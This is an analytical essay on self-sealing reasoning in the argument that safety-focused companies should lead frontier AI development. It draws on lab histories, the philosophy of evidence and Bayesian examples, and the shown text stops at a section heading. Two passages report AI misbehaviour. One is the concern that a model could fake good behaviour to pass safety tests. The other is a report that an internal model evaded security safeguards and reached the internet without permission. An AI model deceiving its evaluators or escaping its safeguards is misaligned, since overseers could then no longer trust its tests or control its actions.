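# Self-sealing reasoning in arguments about who should control advanced AI

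## The claim that a safety-focused actor should lead AI development

The safe-leader argument is that, since advanced AI is coming anyway, an actor focused on safety should be at or ahead of the frontier of its development. Founders of several AI companies have given versions of it as a reason for building a technology they also call dangerous. The argument may well be correct, but people can also hold it in a self-sealing way, treating whatever happens as either support for it or irrelevant to it, so that their confidence in it no longer depends on anything they could observe.

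The argument has three premises: advanced AI could do enormous harm if its makers are careless; somebody will build it soon, whether or not any particular developer abstains; and whoever builds the most capable systems will have the most say over how safe those systems are and how the rest of the industry behaves. The conclusion is that people who take the danger seriously should build these systems rather than leave the work to people who don't.

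A short version of this claim appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic admits that it occupies "a peculiar position" because it is developing a technology that it thinks might be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

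### Frontier AI, the race, and what it means to lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can, for example, both write software and summarise a contract without having been built specifically for either.

Staying at the frontier is expensive because AI models improve as developers enlarge them and train them on more data. Anthropic's founders recall in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the computation used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. In 2019, several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with greater size and more data. After that, developers could expect to make progress if they had enough money and to fall behind if they didn't.

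Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that such a system is the likely result if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two.

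Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, and each worries about what happens if another gets there first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each either slow down or race. Both would prefer that both slow down rather than both race, but a developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence to the other. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so both race.

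The companies describe their own position similarly. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced labs in several countries. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Many people developing AI therefore say they would like a way to slow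 it, but few propose to slow down alone.

Leading development is only one of the kinds of power at issue, and people often conflate it with the others. To lead is to have the most capable models. To control a system is to decide who may run it, change it or switch it off. (Engineers also use "control" for the question of whether any human can steer the system at all.) To govern its use is to set rules that bind other people, including those who had no part in building it. Aviation keeps these powers fairly separate. One firm designs the best aircraft, airlines decide when they fly, and a public agency can ground them. Amodei uses the same comparison when he proposes that government should have the power to block the release of a model that fails safety tests. Under that proposal, a company could lead development without governing how AI is used. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes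 a related distinction. It says the company wants the benefits of AGI, access to it and governance of it to be "widely and fairly shared", but it does not include development in that list.

### How the argument recurred

DeepMind was the earliest of these companies. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started it in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails*. Press reports at the time said the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The idea was that safety-minded researchers could work inside a company rich enough to lead AI development, under terms that would restrain it.

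The private reasoning of OpenAI's founders is unusually well documented because a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog made their messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email contained most of the argument for a safety-focused leader, except the part about safety. Altman added that a month later, when he proposed a project that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement".

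OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Two months later, Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence beyond Musk's word that DeepMind had such a philosophy, but they do show how much of the case for OpenAI rested on a judgement about a rival's character.

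The new organisation soon needed far more money than donors would give. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) describes how its structure then changed. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and Microsoft invested a first billion dollars. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour, but he returned within five days and the board was replaced. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. The original nonprofit, now a foundation, owns 26% of it, and Microsoft owns 27%.

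By then, some of OpenAI's staff had followed its founders' example and started their own lab. The group, which included the leaders of the GPT-3 project, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic explained that they did this because they thought AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and, in its words, "we aren't confident it will go well". They also argued, as Altman's emails had not, that safety researchers need frontier models to study, because some dangers might appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders and its former chief scientist, also left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that safe superintelligence would be its only product.

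Each of these later foundings added another developer to the field. The founders could reply that people who cared less about safety would have entered it anyway.

### Among the leaders, ahead, or alone

"A careful actor should lead" can mean at least three things: that a careful actor should be among the leaders, that it should be ahead of everyone else, or that it should be the only one building advanced AI. It matters which claim someone is making, because a reason for being among the leaders is often not a reason for being the only one.

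Anthropic's published case is mostly for being among the leaders. Its constitution refers to "labs" in the plural. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic asks only that safety-conscious researchers not be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". The essay also describes how the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, held it back from the public for a time, and began releasing Claude once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. If the aim is to study dangerous properties in large models, a lab in close second place can do so nearly as well as the leader.

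A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities and would release only "second-best" models. The critic says it later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Such an impression is hard to prove, and Anthropic promised less in its published essay than the critic says people heard in private. It wrote there that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the matter a balancing act. Still, the pressure to be ahead is plain enough in the company's more recent documents. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core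 of the business plan to be AI that improves AI. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, and that it will not pace itself unless the industry does too.

Altman and Musk argued to each other in 2015 and 2016 that a careful actor should be ahead. Altman emphasized being "first" in his emails, and Musk wrote of being "whipped by Deepmind". Their colleague Greg Brockman shared the ambition but put a limit on it, writing to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should not be willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the same message he hoped that OpenAI would keep other developers honest by example, which requires only that it be among the leaders. Safe Superintelligence is harder to place, but its position is probably closer to wanting to be ahead than to wanting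 to be among the leaders, because a company that means to go straight to superintelligence has little to show for its plan unless it arrives early.

Few companies openly say that a careful actor should lead AI development alone, and the current leaders say the opposite. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that the company does not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, opens with the question of whether a small group will hold power. The same month, in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he blamed the "totalizing philosophy" of "being the one to control AGI" for making people do crazy things. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that in August he repeated the worry that a handful of companies or people would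 end up in control. Amodei warns that AI's rapid progress could let "a range of dangerous actors" seize power by surprise.

These statements deserve to be taken at face value, but they cover only who should hold power over AI and enjoy its benefits. A company can want both spread widely while it alone trains the best model and runs it on its own machines. The early emails show how a company can end up in that position without anyone arguing for it. In June 2015, Altman proposed a "distributed version of the future" along with a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it was not obvious.

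Two years later the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a business, and Musk wanted initial control, which he said would "change quickly". Sutskever and Brockman objected. In a September 2017 letter reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, they told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. (Tom's Hardware attributes the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to Musk, but it comes from this letter.) They also admitted that they had almost not raised this concern, because the idea of success had seemed so hubristic that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success".

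That confession points to how the two claims are linked. If the first very capable system lets its owner build the next one much faster than anyone else can, the leader may end up alone, whatever its intentions. If rivals can catch up within months, the lead is temporary and the two claims remain quite distinct. A company that argues for being ahead should therefore tell its audience which of these outcomes it expects.

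### Who gains, and who can check

The people who make the safe-leader argument often stand to gain from it. That does not make the argument wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to examine their reasoning. In its share-sale documents, for example, Anthropic offers investors a stake in building technology that it says could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

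Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes who would control the company. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So if investors, regulators and recruits accept the argument, the people making it gain both money and a lasting say over a company they expect to be very powerful. OpenAI's leaders are in a similar position. Murray and Andhov wrote in May 2026 that the company was preparing for a listing at a valuation of up to a trillion dollars.

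The founders know about this problem. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its whole picture of rapid progress might be wrongheaded, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". But outsiders can do little to check for such bias, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic said in the same essay that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field, and that serious safety research needs a kind of access to large models that ordinary customers do not have. These positions are defensible, but they leave the public dependent on the company's word.

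Other premises cannot be tested because nobody can observe how fast AI would have developed if OpenAI or Anthropic had never been founded. The courts have also done little to settle the matter. Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had done so.

Even good access to a model may not show whether it is safe. Anthropic wrote that if a model behaves well on very hard tests, including ones that tempt it to misbehave, the world could be in a very optimistic scenario, in which safety is fairly easy, or in one of the most pessimistic, in which the model has learned to fake good behavior. The company thought telling the two apart would be "nearly impossible" with most methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

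## What makes an argument self-sealing

Whether an argument is self-sealing depends on how a person treats the evidence they get. Outsiders can't easily check what AI companies say about their own models, but that alone doesn't make anyone's argument self-sealing. Even when evidence is scarce or private, the people who have it may weigh it fairly.

Scholars of rhetoric, pseudoscience and conspiracy theories have described this fault, and their definitions differ in ways that change who is guilty of it.

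### Definitions of the fault

Zarefsky (2014), in *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles*, defines a self-sealing argument as one whose advocate can turn challenges into further support. Nobody can dislodge such an argument, even though it may be far from obviously true.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, sets a weaker condition for belief in conspiracies. She calls such a belief "self-insulated" when the believer takes the conspiracy itself as a reason to dismiss any counter-evidence that might turn up in normal circumstances. (Evidence from time travel or an all-knowing oracle doesn't count.) In her probability notation, the belief is self-insulated if P(C|E) = P(C) for every such piece of counter-evidence E, where P(C) is the believer's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the conspiracy C exists, and P(C|E) is their confidence after learning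 E.

Zarefsky's advocate can treat bad news as a reason for more confidence, while Napolitano's believer stays equally confident. "Self-sealing" in the broad sense covers both. The formula also works for any factual claim, whether or not it involves a conspiracy. But Napolitano's definition also requires that the excuse for dismissing counter-evidence come from the belief itself, and this part is worth keeping. Someone who ignores counter-evidence out of laziness doesn't have a self-insulated belief. In the safe-leader argument, the equivalent would be a person who, whenever they hear that a careful leader has made the race worse, replies that a worse race makes a careful leader even more necessary.

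Boudry and Hofhuis (2024), in *On epistemic black holes*, describe the special case of belief systems that include intelligent agents who are trying not to be found, such as conspirators. A person who believes in such agents should expect to find little evidence for them, and perhaps some evidence against them. But the same lack of evidence fits countless other hidden agents equally well. A believer would expect to find little evidence of a secret plot whether bankers or generals were behind it, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

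### Five ways to protect a belief

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman collected the moves that protect beliefs from criticism, in work that became a chapter of Boudry's thesis, *Here be dragons*. They sorted them into five types:

- Moving targets. A believer words a claim so loosely that many outcomes fit it, as astrologers do in horoscopes, or shrinks the claim after it fails. Jehovah's Witnesses did the latter when the Second Coming predicted for 1873–74 did not occur. They said that Christ had returned, but invisibly.
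- Causes that people infer only afterwards. If a ritual works, the healer must have performed it properly, and if it doesn't, the healer must have made a mistake. Freud similarly wrote that one could postulate how much libido it takes to make a person ill only after the illness had appeared.
- Conspiracy thinking. The believer treats contrary evidence as something the conspirators planted, and often uses the theory to explain why critics reject it. Freud thought people resisted psychoanalysis because they were repressing the very wishes it brought to light.
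- Changing the rules of debate. Some advocates of alternative medicine hold that every patient is unique, so that no trial can sensibly group patients together and compare them.
- Escape clauses. The believer brings in some unmeasurable factor when a prediction fails. Some parapsychologists, for example, have suggested that sceptical observers give off a negative psychic force that cancels the effect under study.

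Boudry and Braeckman call a move an immunizing strategy if a defender brings it in from outside the belief system, and an epistemic defence mechanism if it is part of the system itself. Vague horoscopes are an immunizing strategy, since nothing in astrology requires vagueness. Freud's account of resistance is a defence mechanism because it follows from his theory that people repress certain wishes, and people who do that will probably object to hearing about them. The two are often hard to tell apart. A parapsychologist who calls psychic powers elusive may be excusing a failed experiment or stating the theory, and nobody has the authority to settle which.

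The safe-leader argument can be protected in both ways. An advocate can argue that a careful developer should be ahead of everyone, then retreat under criticism to the milder claim that it should be among the leaders. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this sort of retreat to the defense of a medieval castle, whose owners prefer to occupy the open land (the bailey) but withdraw to a stone tower (the motte) when someone attacks.

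The premise that advanced AI is dangerous can also protect the argument from counterevidence. When the leading company has an accident, an advocate can correctly say that the accident confirms this premise. But the accident may also count against the claim that the company's leadership makes AI safer. An advocate makes the argument self-sealing by counting only the first effect, when an honest assessment would include both.

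### Circular, unfalsifiable, self-fulfilling and well-supported claims

People often use "self-sealing" loosely for several other kinds of argument, including circular ones. A circular argument assumes its conclusion among its premises. For example, someone might say that the most responsible company should lead, and that we can tell which company is most responsible because it is the one that should lead. If they would drop this argument after one bad accident, it isn't self-sealing.

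A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could conflict with it. Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory has to risk refutation, and that rescuing it with an excuse lowers its scientific standing. Later philosophers, including Imre Lakatos, pointed out that scientists always test a theory together with other assumptions, such as that their instruments work, and can blame one of those when a prediction fails. Every scientific theory has some protection of this kind, so it can't be a fault in itself.

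Unlike unfalsifiability, which is a property of a claim, self-sealing depends on the person who holds the claim. "Rivals will copy this company's safety policy within a year" is easy to falsify, but someone can still hold it in a self-sealing way by loosening what they mean by "copy" each time a year runs out.

A self-fulfilling belief helps to make itself true. If every developer believes that the others will race, each of them races, and their beliefs turn out to be true. Evidence of racing then supports the claim that there is a race, but it doesn't show that the race would have happened if developers had believed something else. The premise that AI is "coming anyway" depends on that stronger claim.

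A well-supported belief can look self-sealing from the outside, because a single contrary report barely changes the mind of someone who has seen a great deal of evidence. Unlike a self-sealing belief, it would change in response to enough contrary reports.

The same proposition can be sealed for one person and open for another, depending on how each responds to counterevidence. Napolitano builds this into her definition. She imagines someone who believes that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies are hiding the fact. If this person would begin to doubt the belief when acupuncture failed to cure their flu, it isn't self-insulated, however odd it may be. Another believer might dismiss the same failure by deciding that the drug companies had corrupted the acupuncturist.

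Boudry and Braeckman doubt that one can always neatly separate a theory from its defenders. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum wanted to distinguish Freud's theory, which he thought falsifiable, from the stubbornness of some Freudians. They reply that it is often unclear who gets to decide which claims belong to the theory and which are excuses for it. This difficulty is, if anything, worse for the safe-leader argument, which has no founding text and many versions. Calling the argument itself "self-sealing" is therefore too loose. A fair accusation names a person or an organisation and points to what they said about particular evidence.

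### The test in probabilities

Probability theory makes the fault easier to pin down. Let H be a claim and E an observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

An observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1. The updated odds on the claim are the previous odds multiplied by the ratio.

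Suppose an observer is 70% confident in H, the claim that a company's lead improves safety across the industry. She is waiting to see whether rivals copy the company's new safety policy. She thinks they will copy it with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false, since they might copy it for another reason, such as customer pressure.

Before she finds out, the probability that she will see copying is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. Of that 0.57, the part in which H is true is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The same steps give her figures for the case in which rivals don't copy:

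| What rivals do | Probability beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Her belief in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the policy | 0.57 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.42 / 0.57 ≈ 0.74 |
| Don't copy it | 0.43 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.28 / 0.43 ≈ 0.65 |

If she averages the two possible beliefs, giving each the weight of its probability, she gets 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70, which is where she started. This is no accident of the numbers. For any claim and any observation,

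P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

The average belief a person should expect to hold after looking at the evidence (the expected posterior) equals the belief they hold before looking (the prior). So if one of two possible outcomes would make them more confident, the other must make them less confident.

Now suppose an advocate also starts at 0.70. If rivals copy the policy, he'll say that leadership works. If they don't, he'll say that rivals are reckless and a careful leader is needed more than ever. Either way, he'll raise his belief to 0.74. His expected belief is therefore 0.74 while his present belief is 0.70, which is an error whatever the facts about AI are. If he is sure that either outcome will give him good reason to raise his belief, he already has good reason to raise it now.

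A milder version of the mistake is probably more common. The advocate raises his belief to 0.74 if rivals copy the policy but leaves it unchanged if they don't. His expected belief is then about 0.72, which is still too high. If copying is more probable when H is true, not copying must be less probable when H is true, so he has to count both as evidence or neither.

A person who stays at 0.70 in both cases is Napolitano's believer. They don't break this rule as long as they think copying is equally probable whether H is true or false, but they can't then cite copying as a success. If they say the same about every observation that anyone is likely to make, their 70% has to rest entirely on something other than a track record.

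The test applies to how a person would respond to each possible outcome, so one rise in confidence after one event proves nothing. It also does not establish whether 0.6 and 0.5 were sensible figures, and someone who badly wants H to be true may choose figures that favor it.

The required changes in belief can also be small. Someone talking to the observer might not notice her confidence fall from 0.70 to 0.65, but if five rivals independently declined to copy the policy, it should fall to about 0.43. A person who began at 99.9% would need about 31 such refusals to reach even odds. Someone who barely reacts to one failed prediction may therefore be reasoning well.

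### Dulles and Team B

John Foster Dulles was the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Zarefsky examines his public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, Soviet efforts at disarmament, and the confrontations known as "brinkmanship". In all three cases, he finds that Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control.

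Suppose a statesman with this habit claims that firm pressure makes the Soviet Union easier to deal with. If Moscow offers talks, he credits the pressure, and if Moscow refuses, he blames the Soviet character. In December 1953 the State Department's bulletin printed a statement by Dulles under the heading "Soviet note a victory for Western diplomacy". The heading may have been fair, but if a friendly note is evidence that the policy is working, then a hostile note, or none, has to count at least slightly against it. Someone who counts only the friendly notes makes the milder mistake described above, and their confidence in the policy can only go up. Zarefsky concludes that such an argument hinders thoughtful self-evaluation and makes it very hard to change course.

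A critic makes the reverse mistake by attributing a company's careful acts to marketing and its careless acts to its true nature. This critic can only become more hostile, whatever the company does.

Dulles's speeches may not show what he believed, however. According to the dissertation *The truth is our weapon*, he and President Eisenhower privately committed to competitive coexistence with the Soviet Union and gave up on liberating Eastern Europe by military means, while publicly trying to "educate" their allies about the Soviet threat. If that is right, Dulles made a sealed argument in public while holding more flexible views in private. Likewise, company leaders' essays and investor documents are evidence of the case they make, but only indirect evidence of how they think.

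Team B made a simpler mistake. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed a panel of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, to write a rival to the agency's own estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The panel thought the agency had been too trusting about Soviet intentions. It considered, among other questions, whether the Soviet navy could detect American submarines by some means other than sound. It had no evidence that the Soviets had deployed such a system. But its report argued that they might already have done so, because after so much Soviet research the lack of a deployed system was hard to understand.

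Part of this reasoning is sound. Years of costly research are a good reason to think that a weapon may exist, and analysts who study a secretive state should expect it to hide things. These are reasons for a high prior, but the missing evidence can't raise the probability further. If the Soviets had no such system, analysts would almost certainly see no sign of one. If the Soviets had one, analysts would see no sign of it only if it was well hidden. Even assuming it was perfectly hidden, the likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is about 1. On any more realistic assumption the ratio is below 1, and seeing nothing should make the analysts somewhat less confident that the system exists.

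Team B would surely have treated the discovery of a working system as evidence that one existed. So on this point its members would have become more confident whatever the agency found, which the expected-posterior rule forbids. This doesn't show that they were wrong about the Soviet navy, since people can reach true conclusions by bad inferences. It is also one passage in a long report, and Team B wrote "could" rather than "must". The passage shows a sealed inference, but it would take much more evidence to show that the whole panel had closed its mind.

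### When resisting evidence is rational

Several philosophers think the charge of self-sealing is usually unfair. Brian Keeley, whose 1999 article Napolitano quotes and answers, observed that conspirators try to mislead investigators. Someone who suspects a conspiracy therefore has a principled reason to expect false evidence, and isn't inventing an excuse when it turns up. Natural scientists rarely face this problem, because the things they study don't try to mislead them. Keith Harris adds that people who suspect a conspiracy can predict that apparent evidence against it will emerge, and that such predictions usually come true. For example, the Nixon administration denied any part in the 1972 Watergate break-in, and reporters who took the denial as a refutation would have missed a real conspiracy.

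The arithmetic gives them considerable support. Suppose an investigator is 30% confident that officials took part in a crime. She thinks they will deny it with probability 0.95 if they are guilty and 0.99 if they are innocent, since a few innocent people confess. A denial would lower her confidence to about 29%, and a confession would raise it to about 68%. She is right to give a denial little weight because she expected one either way, and this remains rational because other evidence could still move her.

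A denial could reasonably raise her confidence if guilty officials were more likely than innocent ones to deny the crime. That might be true of an elaborate, unprompted denial. But then the absence of such a denial must lower her confidence. Keeley is right that believers can sometimes treat apparent counter-evidence as support, as long as they accept this consequence.

Scientists have a second good reason to resist evidence. When a prediction fails, a helper assumption may be to blame. In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and observers then found Neptune.

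Call Newton's theory H and the assumption that there were no unknown planets A. If the observation rules out only the combination of H and A, then the new confidence in H is

P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A | H)).

Suppose an astronomer was 95% sure of Newton's theory and only 50% sure that there were no more planets. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing the odd orbit, she should still be about 90% sure of Newton's theory. If she had been 99% sure that there were no more planets, her confidence in the theory should fall to about 16%. Most of the doubt should fall on whichever belief she held less firmly at the start. She therefore has to settle how much she trusts the helper assumption before the prediction fails. If she lowers that trust afterwards just to save the theory, she could do the same for any theory.

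The proposal that Neptune existed differs in a similar way from the excuses in *Here be dragons*. An astrologer whose forecast fails may say that the position of the stars at conception matters as well as their position at birth, but not mention conception when a forecast succeeds. Nothing limits when the astrologer can use this assumption, and it yields nothing new that anyone could check, whereas astronomers could check the Neptune proposal by pointing their telescopes where it placed the planet.

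Napolitano grants that belief in a conspiracy justifies some resistance to evidence, but denies that it can justify complete resistance. She argues that a theory detailed enough to explain an event also makes predictions that can fail. If someone thinks that officials demolished the Twin Towers with a particular explosive, a lack of residue counts against their theory. They can avoid such failures by saying only that someone was behind the attacks and is hiding the truth, but a theory that vague explains very little. It's also hard to see what evidence, beyond distrust of the official account, could have led anyone to it. If the conspirators could spoil any prediction investigators might make, she thinks the investigators should suspend judgement rather than believe the theory.

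This is convincing against complete resistance to evidence, but a vague belief can be reasonable. An auditor who finds money missing and records shredded has good reason to believe that somebody is hiding something before she knows who. It's also unclear how many people resist evidence completely. Napolitano thinks it plausible that many believers in outlandish theories do, but concedes that only empirical research could show it. The frustration of arguing with such people is weak evidence that they resist completely, because they are usually just as frustrated with their critics.

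Napolitano's treatment of distrust is more useful for ordinary cases. She imagines Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are covering it up. If Anna already had separate reasons to distrust doctors, scientists and the press, she may be rational to ignore what they tell her, and her belief isn't self-insulated in Napolitano's sense. If she had no such reasons and decides that a doctor is part of the cover-up only because he contradicts her, she is using the belief to protect itself. Simion's *Resistance to Evidence* takes a stricter view, on which people have a duty to form and update their beliefs on available, undefeated evidence, and resisting easily available evidence is a kind of malfunction. But the two positions are closer than they look, because a good independent reason to distrust a source can defeat its evidence. Most of the dispute is then about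 whether the reason for distrust is a good one and whether the person had it beforehand.

There is also a limit to how much missing evidence a hidden plot can explain. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) starts from the idea that a past event usually leaves many separate traces. Someone hiding a crime has to remove each one, because wiping away a footprint leaves the fingerprints. A conspiracy involves several people over time, so it should leave more traces than a lone criminal would. Even the Soviet secret police and the US intelligence agencies failed to keep some very embarrassing plots secret. Boudry admits that this record is biased, since nobody can count undiscovered conspiracies. Still, each time an expected trace fails to appear, any conspirators must have been cleverer or luckier than previously assumed, so a believer should become less confident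 that they exist.

A model that faked good behaviour to pass its safety tests would hide the evidence of its deception, as a conspiracy would. Anthropic's worry about such models is not a sign of self-sealing reasoning, but it limits what people can conclude from a pass. If a faking model is almost as likely to pass as a safe one, a pass is neither strong evidence of safety for a company to cite nor evidence of deception for a pessimist to cite. Both need another kind of evidence and should be able to say what they would expect it to show.

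The charge of self-sealing is therefore justified against someone who would grow more confident whatever happened, who counts an outcome as evidence only when it is welcome, or who rejects a source only because it disagrees with them. Resisting evidence is not enough, because the person may have expected that evidence all along or have good independent grounds to distrust its source. An accuser has to show one of the three patterns in what the person has actually said, preferably on two occasions when the evidence pointed in opposite directions. Otherwise the accusation can itself become an immunizing strategy, since a critic who treats every reply as further proof of a closed mind never has to answer any of them.

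## The argument premise by premise

Someone can weigh evidence fairly and still rely on a false premise. The three-premise version of the safe-leader argument also leaves out things that its supporters need, such as the assumption that a careful developer will stay careful once it leads. A fuller version has five premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whoever abstains.
2. Developers differ enough in care to change how it turns out.
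3. A careful developer needs a place at the frontier to have much influence.
4. The good it does there exceeds the harm it does by adding to the race.
5. It will use its position as it has promised.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so being fairly sure of each isn't enough. If the premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

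### Will somebody build it anyway?

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the best defence of the claim that advanced AI is coming regardless. He thinks powerful AI is so simple to build that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on, because the technology is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce a ban. He concludes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable".

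Some supporters' case depends entirely on this premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he doesn't think its medical and economic benefits justify the risk of building superintelligence with today's knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might otherwise do it. Amodei relies on the premise less, because he also thinks the benefits are great and careful developers can make the risks very small.

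Remmelt Ellen, who has long worked with the research programme AI Safety Camp, objects that the people who called rapid progress inevitable caused it themselves. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 when, according to Ellen, no other company was prepared to train models on text at that scale. Google had invented the transformer, the network design these models use, but its executives did not invest heavily until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen draws here on the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that Chinese companies and investors also waited until ChatGPT had shown that there was money to be made. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

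That figure is only a guess, but the history is evidence against "nearly as fast" as a description of 2019. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, when many developers know the recipe and have the money to follow it. The premise may have been false when people first acted on it and become true because they did. A company deciding what to do now needs to know only whether the premise is true today, but outsiders deciding how far to trust its leaders' forecasts should also consider the earlier mistake, if it was one.

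The phrase "whoever abstains" also leaves open how many developers abstain. One company's withdrawal might change very little, but withdrawal by all the leaders might change a great deal. Some critics think that if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, everyone else would need another five to ten years, because the rest mostly follow their lead. This is also a guess, and it gets less plausible as the followers catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) denies that any AI future is inevitable. He argues that money determines the direction in which technologies develop, and that regulation can change where the money goes.

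Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this objection some support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. This began with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In January he had seen room for only a "slight moderation", which democracies could manage if they denied autocracies advanced chips. By September he wanted a larger slowdown, but he argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The former Trump official David Sacks made a similar point about adversaries catching up, and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

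AI companies have held back to some extent. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. These delays show that a leading company has some choice about its pace, though they are too short to show that anyone could stop AI. The defensible version of the premise is therefore that somebody will build advanced AI eventually, and that abstaining delays it by an uncertain amount of time.

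### George the chemist

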